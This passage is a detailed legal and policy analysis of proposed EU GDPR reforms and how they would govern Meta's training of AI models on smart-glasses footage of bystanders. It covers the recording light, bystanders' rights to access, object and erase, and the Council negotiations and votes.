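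Recital 33 of the Council of the EU's May draft explains these conditions in more detail. The developer must not need the sensitive data for its purpose and must take effective measures to avoid it during both development and operation. It must document its assessment and monitor whether the measures work. It must erase the data unless erasure is impossible or requires "manifestly disproportionate effort", in which case it may protect the data instead. The recital's main example is data memorised in a model that the developer would have to re-engineer to remove it.

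That example would probably become the normal case after training, since retraining a large model to remove one man outside a kidney clinic costs far more than filtering its outputs. Under the reform, a company that found the clip before training would have to erase it, but one that found it afterwards could often leave its effects in the model and block the outputs.

It is debatable whether street footage counts as "incidental and residual". The few seconds outside the clinic in a single clip of a town centre clearly do, but across millions of clips from streets, homes and hospitals, Meta can be certain of collecting health data, religious symbols and intimate scenes. The May draft also required that the controller "did not initially envisage" processing the sensitive data. Meta could qualify if this means that it did not plan to use the data. If it means that Meta did not foresee processing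 the data, Meta would find that very difficult to claim, given the annotators' accounts of what they saw.

Whether Meta could use the exception would also depend on the purpose of the training, because the recital excludes sensitive data that is necessary for that purpose. Training a model to recognise buildings does not require information about who is leaving a clinic. But if Meta wanted the assistant to tell blind wearers that someone ahead is using a wheelchair, it might need pictures that reveal disability, and it would then have to find another exception.

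People who label footage notice what is in it. If an annotator working for Meta described a woman taking medication, Meta would find it hard to argue that nobody had identified the health data, and the duty to erase it would apply. The ban on giving such data to third parties would not by itself stop Meta from sending clips to a contractor, because the contractor would be a processor, which the GDPR does not count as a third party.

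The exception for sensitive data would also give bystanders some protection. Meta would have to try to avoid and delete such data without being asked, whereas the Cologne court let it wait for a request from the person concerned. In return, Meta could rely on a statutory exception instead of a contestable analogy with search engines.

The Council's position contains another exception for sensitive data, which covers biometric *verification*. This is when software compares someone's face with one stored template to confirm that they are who they claim to be, as when a person unlocks an account. The May draft distinguished this from *identification*, in which software searches a database to find out who somebody is. The exception would not cover glasses that compared a stranger's face with a collection of stored faces, because that is identification.

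### Is a picture for the assistant a prompt?

Under recital 33 of the May draft, the exception should not cover sensitive data "collected through prompts during the deployment" of an AI system. This limit could remove most of the exception's value for Meta's glasses. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported the restriction at the time.

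It is unclear whether the Council's October position still contains the sentence. Cornelißen's account of that position sets out the duties to avoid, delete and contain sensitive data but does not mention prompts, and neither does White's shorter report. These summaries may simply have left the sentence out, particularly if it is in a recital. The recitals of ST 14756/2026 are the place to check, though Parliament could add or remove such an exclusion either way.

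If the final law includes the exclusion, much will depend on what counts as a prompt. The AI Act does not define the word. In ordinary technical use, a prompt is whatever a user gives a model to get an answer, which can include pictures if the model accepts them. When the wearer asks about the post office, the spoken question makes no sense without the photo. The prompt therefore probably includes both the question and the photo, including the image of anyone standing in front of the building.

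Meta could propose a narrower definition of "prompt" that covers only what the user deliberately says or types and treats the camera's images as background information. That definition is easier to defend for a live AI session, in which the glasses collect images for several minutes and the wearer may ask about only one of them. It is hardest to defend when the wearer uploads a gallery video to Meta AI and asks for a caption.

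The purpose of the exclusion supports the broader definition. The exception is meant for developers who assemble huge datasets and cannot check every item. Sensitive information in prompts is different because a company that runs an assistant knows users will tell it about their illnesses, beliefs and relationships. It can also expect people wearing smart glasses to send it the same kind of information about others.

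Meta might also argue that the exclusion applies only while the assistant is answering, not to later training. The recital's wording makes this argument difficult because it refers to how the company collected the data. Copying a picture from a prompt into a training set doesn't change how Meta collected it.

An exclusion that appears only in a recital would be weaker than one in Article 9. The Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Meta could argue that Article 9(2)(k) contains no exception for prompts and that a recital cannot create one. An authority would reply that the recital merely explains why data from prompts is not "incidental". The authority's argument seems better, but the Council or Parliament could avoid the dispute by putting the exclusion in the article.

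With the exclusion, chatbot companies could still ask users for explicit consent to train on what they disclose about themselves. Meta has no practical way to ask the man filmed leaving the clinic, so it would usually have to remove the sensitive scenes before training.

### Pseudonymised data and faces

Whoever holds the key to pseudonymised data can still trace it back to a person. For example, a hospital might send researchers a table that identifies each patient by a number, and keep the list that matches numbers to names.

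The Commission wanted a narrower definition of personal data. Under the wording quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, information that an organisation cannot link to a person would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The Council rejected this definition, and EDRi welcomed the rejection in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

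The Council's Article 25a brings back part of the idea. As Cornelißen explains, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If that third party passes the data to somebody who can, the GDPR would apply again. A company that processes data on another's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would explain what effective pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes the definition as unchanged only on the surface and the new rules as a way to make AI training easier.

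The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in a 2025 case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The Board had sent the consultancy Deloitte some comments it had collected from people affected by a bank's collapse, with codes in place of names. According to the National Law Review, the Court held that pseudonymised data may fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. The Court assessed the duty to inform people from the original controller's perspective at the time of collection. Article 25a would write much of this existing interpretation into legislation.

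The proposed reform should change very little for footage that shows unblurred faces. If a company replaces the name of a video file with a code, a woman filmed at a tram stop is still just as recognisable. Her friends could identify her without any additional information, and a company could compare her face with pictures online. Her voice could also identify her. Blurring her face and altering her voice would help, but some recipients might still identify her from her clothes, her route and the time of the recording.

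Article 25a would also do little to help Meta's own training on pictures its customers send. Meta holds the original picture and can link it to the wearer's account, and perhaps to a time and place. Meta would therefore find it hard to show that it cannot identify the people in the picture, especially those who live with the wearer. Its contractors could not use Article 25a to avoid the GDPR either, since they label the footage on Meta's behalf.

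The provision could matter if Meta shared processed footage with another developer. Models that control robot hands learn mainly from the wearer's movements. Meta could turn a cooking video into a sequence of hand positions with no faces, voices or account details, and give it to a robotics company. If that company had no realistic way to identify the cook or anyone else in the kitchen, it might be able to train on the sequence without having to comply with the GDPR. Meta would still need a legal basis for creating and sharing the sequence.

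The Commission's rejected definition would have gone further because it was not limited to pseudonymised data. A small app developer that received an unblurred picture of a stranger could have argued that it had no means of identifying them. Meta might have argued the same because its glasses do not officially recognise faces. The dormant recognition code in its app would have weakened that argument, since the definition also covered means that a company is reasonably likely to use.

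### A stranger in a café

Suppose a wearer starts a live AI session in a café and asks the assistant which cakes on the counter contain nuts. At the next table, a stranger injects insulin while telling a friend about her work. Meta answers the question and wants to keep the clip to train the assistant. The clip contains the stranger's face, her voice and information about her health.

| | Current GDPR, December 2026 | Commission text, November 2025 | Council text, October 2026 |
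|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for training | Legitimate interest is the only realistic option, but its use for AI is disputed | Article 88c explicitly allows legitimate interest for AI, "where appropriate" | Article 88bis explicitly allows legitimate interest for AI |
| Balancing test | Meta must show that the stranger's interests do not outweigh its own, and regulators doubt that it can | The same test, repeated in the article, with enhanced transparency and an unconditional right to object | The same test through the reference to Article 6(1)(f), with the existing right to object |
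| The insulin injection | Prohibited unless an existing exception applies, and none clearly does | A new exception applies if Meta tried to avoid such data, removes what it finds and otherwise protects it | A similar exception for incidental and residual data, which may or may not exclude prompts |

Meta would probably fail the balancing test under all three if it kept the raw clip. The stranger had no reason to expect that a question about cake would put her in a training set, and Meta has no obvious need for her face or conversation to teach a model about food. Under noyb's reading, the result in the last column would differ because the law would presume that Meta's interest prevails.

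Meta's prospects improve if it edits the clip first. It could cut the video to the moment when the wearer looked at the counter, remove the sound from the next table, blur any remaining faces and delete the original. If the stranger is no longer identifiable, the GDPR does not restrict training on what is left. If she is still faintly recognisable in a reflection, Meta could reasonably argue that it has a legitimate interest, and Article 88c or 88bis might decide a close case in its favour.

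The edited clip would also leave out the injection. But if Meta's filter missed it and the company noticed only after training, Meta would have no clear exception under current law for having used it. Under the Council's text, Meta could keep the model if it deleted the clip and blocked outputs that reveal the stranger's condition, provided that it had made a serious effort to filter out such scenes beforehand. Meta probably couldn't use that defence if the exclusion for prompts had survived, because the clip reached Meta as part of the wearer's question.

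## Could a person who was filmed find out and object?

A person who was filmed usually could not find out and object. The recording light on Meta's glasses is hard to see, and it is dim or off when the wearer uses the assistant, which is when a picture is most likely to reach a training set. Anyone who finds out has a right to object under the current GDPR and both versions of the reform. But Meta can act on an objection only if it can find the picture, and it has no name or account to search for if the person is a stranger.

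### When the light comes on

Meta calls the white light on the front of the frame a capture LED. According to Meta, it blinks briefly when the wearer takes a photo for the gallery and keeps blinking while the wearer records a video. The light has no off switch, as PPC Land's *Meta blocks camera on AI glasses if LED light is destroyed* (2026) notes. In 2021, Italy and Ireland questioned Meta about its compliance with privacy law, and the Irish authority doubted that a tiny LED was enough to alert people. Meta and EssilorLuxottica then enlarged the light and made it blink, Reuters reports.

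The Hamburg authority compared the light on the two generations of the Ray-Ban Meta. The table shows its results as PPC Land reports them, except for the entry on second-generation photos, which uses Meta's description.

| What the wearer is doing | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a photo for the gallery | Bright flash of about one second | Brief blink |
| Recording a video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
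| Asking the assistant about the surroundings | Dim | Off |

The last row matters most for AI training, because the newer model shows no light for the pictures that Meta probably trains on. If someone wearing that model films the town centre as a souvenir, the light comes on to alert the woman at the tram stop, but it stays off if the wearer asks the assistant about the old post office behind her.

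Meta chose this difference deliberately. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) argues that people in a restaurant may want to know when someone photographs them because the photographer may share the picture. It says a wearer who asks the glasses to translate a menu, by contrast, wants help and does not intend to save or share anything. This fairly describes what the wearer wants, but it leaves out what Meta may do with the picture afterwards, which gives other diners the same reason to want to know.

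The light also turns on when the glasses record video in autocapture, according to Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses*. In this mode, the glasses record short clips by themselves and the app compiles them into a highlights video. A future model may leave the light off for some uses. Reeves (2026), in *Meta Just Locked Down the Privacy Light*, cites a Financial Times report that Meta is testing glasses that photograph the wearer's surroundings every few seconds. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that Meta did not plan to turn the light on for these photos. The glasses are a prototype, so Meta may never sell them in that form.

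### Can people see it?

Meta says it tested the light's brightness extensively so that people can see it "even during the day", but the Hamburg investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to people who stood close and looked straight at the frame. They thought the second generation's light pattern for video was somewhat easier to notice, because the contrast between off and bright is greater.

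German regulators are divided. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, thinks the LED makes recording recognisable and therefore sees no basis for banning the glasses at present. Someone across a café table could notice the LED, as the agency and Meta argue, but someone across a sunny tram stop could miss it, which would support the Hamburg authority's view. People in the background are more often in the second situation.

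Similarly, Kleanthi Sardeli, a data protection lawyer at noyb, told Soares that the signal is sometimes "not even visible because of environmental conditions".

Some wearers also cover the light on purpose. Meta has made this harder since the Hamburg authority did its tests. In July 2026 it began disabling the camera on second-generation glasses if they detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light. A wearer could still start a recording and then cover the light, because the glasses checked it only at the start. On 27 August Meta extended the check to the whole recording (Kuo, 2026, *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*). TechRadar reported in September that an independent test had confirmed the fix (*Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*).

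The Hamburg authority had also found that certain stickers or paints block the light but let in enough daylight to fool the sensor that detects a cover. Checking the sensor more often would not necessarily stop this. The updates deal only with wearers who want to record secretly, so they don't help a bystander when the light is off because the wearer is using the assistant as Meta intended.

### Do people know what the light means?

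Even a visible light helps only people who know it means the glasses are recording. HateAid, which has filed a criminal complaint over the glasses, surveyed adults and found that 61% did not recognise the LED as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Soares doesn't say how many people responded, how HateAid selected them or what it showed them. The method could affect the results a lot. Someone looking at a close-up has more time to notice the light than a passer-by does, but a still picture wouldn't show it blinking. HateAid also wants a ban on selling the glasses, so the percentages are best treated as rough until another organisation repeats the survey.

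Similarly, only 20% of adults in an American survey were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses with cameras, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026). The question differs from HateAid's, because the 20% would exclude anyone who was only fairly confident.

People nearby could also find out if the wearer told them, but few wearers do so consistently. In a survey of 103 American owners in *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), 4% said they always tell people when they are recording, and nearly a quarter said they never do. The sample is small, and Europeans may behave differently. But people tend to present themselves favourably in surveys, so the true share who always tell others is unlikely to be much higher.

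### What regulators suggest

Most of the practical advice so far is for wearers. In June 2026 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended that wearers inform people nearby, switch off functions they no longer need, and avoid wearing the glasses where people don't expect them. It also advised them to turn the glasses off wherever they would have to turn off a phone, and to get people's consent before posting pictures of them. The EDPB also encourages wearers to tell others explicitly, and lists places where recording may be inappropriate or illegal, including changing rooms, schools, medical facilities and swimming pools.

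Considerate wearers could follow this sensible advice now, but the survey of owners suggests that many will not. Manufacturers and AI providers still have their own duties whether or not wearers follow it.

The EDPB also says smart glasses must warn people clearly when they are recording, according to Digital Journal's *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording* (2026). CNPD, the Luxembourg authority, points out that the light does not always show every function the wearer has activated, and that a light alone cannot satisfy the duty to inform. The CNIL considers the existing signals insufficient because their range is limited. *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026) reports that eight in ten people in a German survey wanted the glasses to show clearly when they are recording.

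Having the light come on whenever the camera does, including when the assistant uses it, would be an obvious improvement. A separate colour could show that the glasses are sending a picture to Meta. These changes would remove the worst gap in the current design, but people would have to learn what the colour meant, and they still would not know who to contact. HateAid asks for "safety by design", which would make the manufacturer responsible for preventing misuse, rather than wearers and the people they film.

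### What the law says people must be told

The GDPR has two sets of rules on informing people. Article 13 applies when a company collects personal data from the person concerned, and requires the company to inform them at that moment. Article 14 applies when the company gets the data from somewhere else. The company then usually has up to a month to inform people, and it doesn't have to inform them individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In that case it must protect their interests in other ways, for example by publishing the information.

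A person filmed by a worn camera has not handed over any data, which might suggest that Article 14 applies. Stockholm's public transport company made this argument after the Swedish data protection authority fined it over its ticket inspectors' body cameras. The cameras recorded images and sound throughout a shift and automatically overwrote the footage after a short time unless an inspector saved it (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*).

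The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected the argument on 18 December 2025, in Case C-422/24, and held that Article 13 applies. The CJEU's *GDPR* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that observing people counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and don't know they are being observed. The company must therefore give passengers certain information immediately. It can put the most important points on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to find. The full information includes who the controller is, why and on what legal basis it processes the data, who receives the data, how long the controller keeps it, and the right to request access and erasure.

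A tram has room for a sign about filming, and passengers can see that the inspector works for the tram company. Smart glasses have only a small light, and the person wearing them looks like anybody else. If Article 13 applies in full, the light is plainly not enough, because people can't tell from it that Meta is involved or what the footage is for.

The judgment may not bind Meta in the same way. The ruling in the CJEU's *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026) mentions only body cameras that ticket inspectors wear on public transport, and the company in that case had sent out its own employees with the cameras. Meta has no employee at the scene, so it could argue that it gets the footage from another source, the wearer. The press release gives this argument some support, because it says Article 14 applies when a company has no direct contact with the person and obtains the data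 from elsewhere.

The argument is strongest for a gallery video that the wearer uploads weeks later, and weaker for the picture of the post office. The glasses take that picture because Meta's assistant needs it, and send it to Meta without the wearer choosing or even seeing it. In effect, Meta observes the street through a camera it designed, and the wearer decides when. The Hamburg authority applies the judgment to the glasses, and the judgment's reasoning about observation fits the assistant well, but a court would have to decide whether it applies.

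If Meta is right, it can probably rely on the exception for cases where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and publish a notice on its website. If the Hamburg authority's approach prevails, Meta has failed to inform the woman when it should have. She remains uninformed either way, but under the Hamburg approach she has a clear breach to complain about if she ever learns of the picture. The missing information also weakens Meta's claim that she could have expected the training.

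### The right to object in the three texts

Under current law, Article 21(1) of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. While the company checks whether its grounds prevail, the person can demand under Article 18 that it restrict the data, which means it may store the data but generally not use it.

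The man leaving the kidney clinic could easily give reasons for objecting, and so could someone hiding from a violent former partner. The woman talking on her phone might have no reason except that she doesn't want Meta to train on her face. Meta could reply that this applies to everybody and is not about her particular situation. An authority might still accept her objection because Meta collected the picture without telling her, but the outcome is less predictable.

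Before training, Meta would find it hard to show a compelling need for any one clip, because it has millions of others and the model would be practically the same without it. After training, Meta would probably argue that removing the clip's influence requires a costly new training run. That argument is stronger in practice, but it depends on Meta having used the clip before the person in it had any chance to object.

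Current law gives people an unconditional right to object only to direct marketing, which is advertising aimed at a particular person, so the right does not cover AI training. Someone who objects to direct marketing does not have to give a reason, and the company cannot refuse.

Under Article 88c of the Commission's November 2025 text, the unconditional right to object would also cover AI that relies on legitimate interest. The woman would not have to give a reason, and Meta could not refuse by claiming compelling grounds. This would be an improvement for people whose only reason is that they don't want to take part. But it would not help them find out that Meta had their picture, and the article does not specify how a company should comply once it has finished training a model.

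In the Council's text of October 2026, Article 88bis refers back to Article 21, so the person would still have to give reasons and the company could refuse on compelling grounds. This removes an improvement that the Commission proposed but that is not yet law. Parliament could still restore it.

Sardeli told Soares that the Council's text would diminish users' control and let companies continue training "without obstacles". It would diminish control only compared with the Commission's proposal, because people already have to justify their objections today. "Without obstacles" overstates it, because a company that cannot demonstrate compelling grounds has to stop.

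Critics fear a presumption in favour of AI in the balancing test. Such a presumption could still weaken objections indirectly if companies argue that their grounds for training also deserve more weight under Article 21. But Article 21 requires compelling grounds, and the new article would not make a company's grounds compelling merely because they concern AI.

Sardeli also argues that people cannot effectively opt out, because they would first have to know about the recording and then walk up to the wearer and ask for its deletion. This argument holds under all three texts. Under Article 21(4), a company must draw people's attention to the right to object no later than its first communication with them. Meta never communicates with the woman at the tram stop, so the deadline for telling her never arrives.

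### Asking Meta for the picture

For a person who notices the glasses and suspects that Meta has a picture of her, the natural first step is an access request under Article 15. Anyone can ask a company whether it processes their personal data. If it does, the company must provide a copy and explain, among other things, why it processes the data, who receives it and where it came from. The company normally has a month to answer and can take two more months if the request is complex.

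Meta can look up a Facebook user's account. The woman who was filmed may have an account too, but nothing connects it to the picture, which Meta received through the wearer's account. If she sends Meta her name and e-mail address, it may truthfully answer that it finds no glasses footage under either, even if it has a clear picture of her face.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that does not need to link data to a named person does not have to collect more information just to identify people and answer their requests. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, that person loses the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and erasure, unless they provide information that makes identification possible. Article 11 does not remove the right to object, which is in Article 21, but Article 12(2) lets the company refuse to act on an objection if it shows that it cannot identify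 the person.

This rule is useful because without it, a company that had deliberately kept names out of its data would have to add them back in case somebody asked. For glasses footage, the awkward result is that Meta can hold a recognisable face, which is personal data, and still be unable to identify the person.

The woman can try to help by sending a photo of herself with the date, time and place. Under the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on video devices, people who ask for CCTV footage should similarly say roughly when they entered the monitored area. A shop with one fixed camera can then find the right few minutes. But Meta would have to search pictures from every pair of glasses that passed the tram stop, which it could do only if it had kept the time and location with each picture. She would also need to remember when she was there, which is unlikely unless she noticed the glasses.

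Face recognition would find her more reliably. She could give explicit consent for Meta to measure her face, but the software would also have to measure the faces of everyone else in the collection, who have not consented. Article 9 restricts this kind of biometric identification. An opt-out list for people who never want to appear in training data would have the same problem, because Meta would have to compare a faceprint of everyone on the list with every face the glasses captured.

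Someone who knows the wearer is in a much better position. The woman in the bedside video that the annotator described could identify her husband's account and give an approximate date, which would allow Meta to find the video. Meta would still have to check that she was the person in it, and might have to blur or cut parts of her copy, since the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others. Partners, relatives and colleagues are also the most likely to appear in many clips, so the right of access could be useful to them.

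A bystander could also ask the wearer to delete the picture. If the GDPR's household exemption covers the wearer's private use, the GDPR does not oblige them to agree, although other laws might. In France, for example, recording someone in a private place without consent can lead to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000, according to the CNIL. Even if the wearer deleted everything in the app, the bystander could not tell from that whether Meta had already copied the picture into a training set.

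The Commission's proposal would also let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Someone who wants to stay out of a training set is not abusing the right, but might have to spend time arguing that they aren't.

### Getting the picture deleted

If Meta finds the picture, the woman can object and request *erasure* under Article 17. A successful objection is one ground for erasure. Another is that the company processed the data unlawfully, which may suit her better because it doesn't depend on her particular situation. If the Hamburg authority is right that Meta generally has no legal basis for training on footage of bystanders, Meta should delete the picture from its training data.

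A person who was filmed has the best chance of objecting if the wearer posted the video publicly, because she can send Meta a link to the exact file. But she may not find it for a long time. HateAid (2026) reports that it is not uncommon for people affected by image-based abuse to learn only years later that pictures of them are online, after the pictures have spread widely. Those cases don't concern AI training, but a delay would matter just as much here because Meta could have trained several models in the meantime. She would not come across a picture that went only to the assistant, even years later, because it never appears online.

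A bystander can object through Meta's own procedure, which the Hamburg authority criticised, but the objection may come too late. A wearer can switch off training in advance for everything they send to the assistant, whereas a bystander's objection comes after the recording. Because it does not apply retroactively, Meta may already have trained on the footage. Article 17 does not exclude data that a company has already used, so Meta would still have to delete a stored copy if the bystander had a valid ground, even if the trained model stayed unchanged.

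Meta's public answer to concerns about bystanders concentrates on the LED light, which its July FAQ describes as one of many privacy features built into the glasses "from the ground up". Those features may reduce covert filming, but a better light does not help people find pictures of themselves that Meta already has.

### Complaining to an authority

The woman can also complain for free to the data protection authority where she lives or works, or where the recording took place. If her complaint concerns Meta's practices across the EU, the authority would normally involve the Irish DPC, the lead regulator for Meta. She can take an authority to court if it doesn't tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing, and she can also sue Meta directly.

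Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who co-founded and runs HateAid, told Soares that "the first hurdle is: Do you know that you are filmed?" People who eventually find out can contact the company or complain, she said, but they still have to discover the processing and challenge it themselves. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student who spoke to Soares at the same event, said it is currently very difficult to prove that a company used someone's data for AI training. Outside tests of a model are too unreliable to provide that proof.

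Both are right about the position of an individual, but a complaint to an authority can solve part of the problem. The GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate that it follows the rules, and an authority can demand Meta's records, inspect its systems and interview its staff, which the woman cannot do. She must still claim that Meta processed her data, and an authority may be reluctant to investigate if her only evidence is that somebody in sunglasses looked at her. A seller's name on the frame, a photo of the wearer or a witness who heard the wearer's question to the assistant would make her complaint more convincing.

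An authority also does not need a complaint, or her picture, to investigate whether Meta trains on pictures of bystanders in general. It could sample the training data, check how well the blurring works and ask what Meta does with pictures taken for the assistant. If it found the training unlawful, it could order Meta to stop, or to blur every bystander before training. Either order would protect the woman at the tram stop without anyone having to find her picture.

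## Who wants the change, who opposes it, and where does it stand?

In April 2026 the EU's governments wanted to delete the article on AI and legitimate interest, but in October they adopted a version of it as part of their negotiating position. Germany had pressed hardest for the article but voted against the position as a whole, reportedly for reasons to do with cookies. The European Parliament has to act next and expects to settle its position in February 2027, but its two lead negotiators disagree about the reform.

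### How the article disappeared

When the Commission proposed the reform in November 2025, it promised only minor changes and a high level of protection, according to noyb. It therefore chose a fast-track procedure. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, businesses were receptive, while trade unions, consumer organisations and digital rights groups attacked the plan as a historic step backwards.

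Two data protection authorities, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, issued Joint Opinion 2/2026 in February 2026. IAPP describes the opinion as generally favourable to the Commission's aims but critical of the narrower definition of personal data. The two bodies wanted the law to define what personal data is, rather than what it is not. They also objected to letting the Commission decide by itself when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

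They objected less strongly to the AI article. They accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI development but saw no need to write this into the GDPR.

In the Council, the government holding the rotating presidency chairs the negotiations and drafts the compromise texts. Cyprus did this in the first half of 2026, and Ireland took over in July. The first Cypriot draft dropped the new definition and several other changes, and EDRi welcomed the deletions. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) records that Germany entered a "scrutiny reservation" on the recitals about AI training in March. This meant that Germany was still examining them and had not yet committed to a position.

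The second draft, dated 15 April, rejected Article 88c outright. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported that a draft of 21 May contained new language allowing AI developers to rely on legitimate interest. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, was therefore premature. Cyprus had put the new language in a recital rather than an article.

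### Why Cyprus wanted only a recital

The Cypriot presidency explained its choice to the other governments on 11 June, in a note published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It opposed a separate article, but it did not dispute that a company developing AI can have a legitimate interest, and it listed the recital among the simplifications it had achieved.

Cyprus, whose government was chairing the negotiations, thought the safeguards in Article 88c largely repeated duties that the GDPR already imposes, which could leave companies and courts unsure how the two sets of rules relate. It also wanted the GDPR to stay neutral between technologies, and warned that an article on AI could look like a special regime and prejudge the balancing test in individual cases. noyb made a stronger version of this criticism in the autumn.

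The GDPR does not rank the six legal bases in Article 6, and each controller has to choose the right one and answer for that choice. The Cypriot presidency also feared that highlighting one of them for AI would undermine this responsibility.

The Council's October text meets some of these objections. It reduces duplication by replacing most of the Commission's safeguards with references to existing articles. But it is still an article about one technology and still highlights one legal basis.

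The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) collects fourteen governments' comments on the June draft. Five governments took a clear position on whether AI needed its own article.

| Government | What it wanted in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Germany | The recital and Article 88c, but without the article's last clause |
| Czechia | Article 88c in some form before the Council closed its position |
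| Poland | More discussion about keeping the article, with better wording |
| Luxembourg | The recital as it stood |
| Netherlands | No article, and either a stricter recital or none |

Germany had supplied some of the recital's wording, but argued that the recital would work only together with a legal basis in an article. It believed European competitiveness depended on companies being able to develop and operate AI in compliance with the GDPR. It told the other governments that Chancellor Friedrich Merz might raise the Council's lack of ambition with the EU's heads of government that week.

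Germany didn't specify in its comments which clause it wanted to remove. The Commission's article ends with the unconditional right to object, so Germany may well have meant that clause. If so, it asked in June for roughly what the Council adopted in October.

The Netherlands wanted the opposite, noting that a majority of the Dutch House of Representatives had adopted a motion against using personal data for AI training without consent. If the recital had to stay, the Dutch government wanted it to cover only processing that was "strictly necessary and proportionate". It also wanted to add the EDPB's criteria for the balancing test. Two of these, people's relationship with the company and whether they know that their data is online, would favour bystanders.

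Most of the other governments did not strongly object to the recital. France asked only to delete a sentence about artists' interests, and Finland was broadly satisfied with the GDPR part of the draft.

### How it came back

The Irish presidency restored the article in September. Le Fil IA's *Europe : menace sur le consentement pour entrainer des IA* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, dates the Irish document to 3 September and says Politico obtained it. The leak drew criticism, and on 21 September the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reported that noyb's Max Schrems was warning of a land grab by AI companies.

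The shift was at least partly due to pressure from governments that wanted a more ambitious reform. Cyprus had already acknowledged in June that some of them doubted whether its draft simplified enough. Ströbele Romero writes that by early October, Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark were consistently calling for further changes, and Germany was pressing hardest.

About a week before that report, Germany had stopped a vote on the package in Brussels, according to Politico. Germany used the delay to propose exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR. Observers considered the proposal unrealistic, and even some of Germany's allies did not support it.

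The Council's voting rules gave these five countries considerable influence. A position needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four governments representing more than 35% can block it. Germany, Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark together have about a third of the population, so one more mid-sized country could have given them a blocking minority. A presidency that wanted a deal before the end of the year had good reason to offer them a concession.

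Other governments resisted. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify using real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to having a rule for one technology. Some countries campaigned for a right to object, and the 2 October draft referred to the existing right. The Council's final text kept the article, with this small concession to its opponents.

Critics also suspected Ireland of favouring the technology companies based there. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) quotes an expert who saw "too much overlap between Big Tech interests and the Irish government". It also describes a reception that Google hosted in Brussels to mark the Irish presidency, while protesters held placards across the street. noyb points out that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

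Ireland's decision to restore the provision can be explained without its ties to the companies. Cyprus had accepted the substance of the change in May, and Germany and Czechia had asked for an article in June. Ireland did, however, have an obvious economic interest and control over the drafting, and its ties to the companies may have made it more willing to restore the provision.

### How the countries voted

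*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position on 21 October, but noyb writes that the Council approved the text "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses".

noyb's description fits Germany's position on the AI article but not its reported vote. The governments voted on the whole package, including the rules on cookies, so a government could support the article and still reject the package.

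Germany's reported reasons concern cookie rules, not protecting people from AI training. Government sources told netzpolitik.org, the German news site that reported the vote, that Germany had wanted the Commission to study the effects of the new cookie rules first. Germany also opposed barring websites from asking users about cookies again for four months after they had answered. It thought three months was enough and wanted exceptions.

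These reasons are consistent with Germany's position in June, when it demanded a study of how such a waiting period would affect media companies that depend on advertising. Its vote is therefore poor evidence that Germany, the largest member state, would help Parliament remove the AI article.

Estonia's vote may have been about AI, since it had objected that the article was not technologically neutral. The same news report gives no reason for Austria's vote. The three countries have only about a fifth of the EU's population, well short of a blocking minority.

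Some Council members may be unenthusiastic about Article 88c even if they accepted the package. The Netherlands did not vote against the package, although it had strongly supported deleting the article four months earlier.

### The case for an explicit rule

AI companies already rely on legitimate interest, and supporters of the change want the law to confirm that this is allowed. They want this because regulators and courts can disagree, as the Hamburg commissioner and the Cologne court did over Meta's training on public posts. Meta can withstand years of such disagreement, but a small developer may abandon a project or train its model outside Europe.

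Meta had complained about this uncertainty before the Commission made its proposal. In September 2024, Meta and other companies, including Ericsson and Spotify, published an open letter calling for quicker and more consistent decisions on using European data for AI training. The demand also comes from outside large companies. In its June comments, Czechia said that both academia and industry saw Article 88c as a practical measure.

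An article would still leave the balancing test open, and the commentary *No Relief for Data Protection in AI* (June 2026) predicts that the Commission's version would therefore have limited practical value for companies. A developer of a medical chatbot would still need legal advice after the reform, but on one fewer question.

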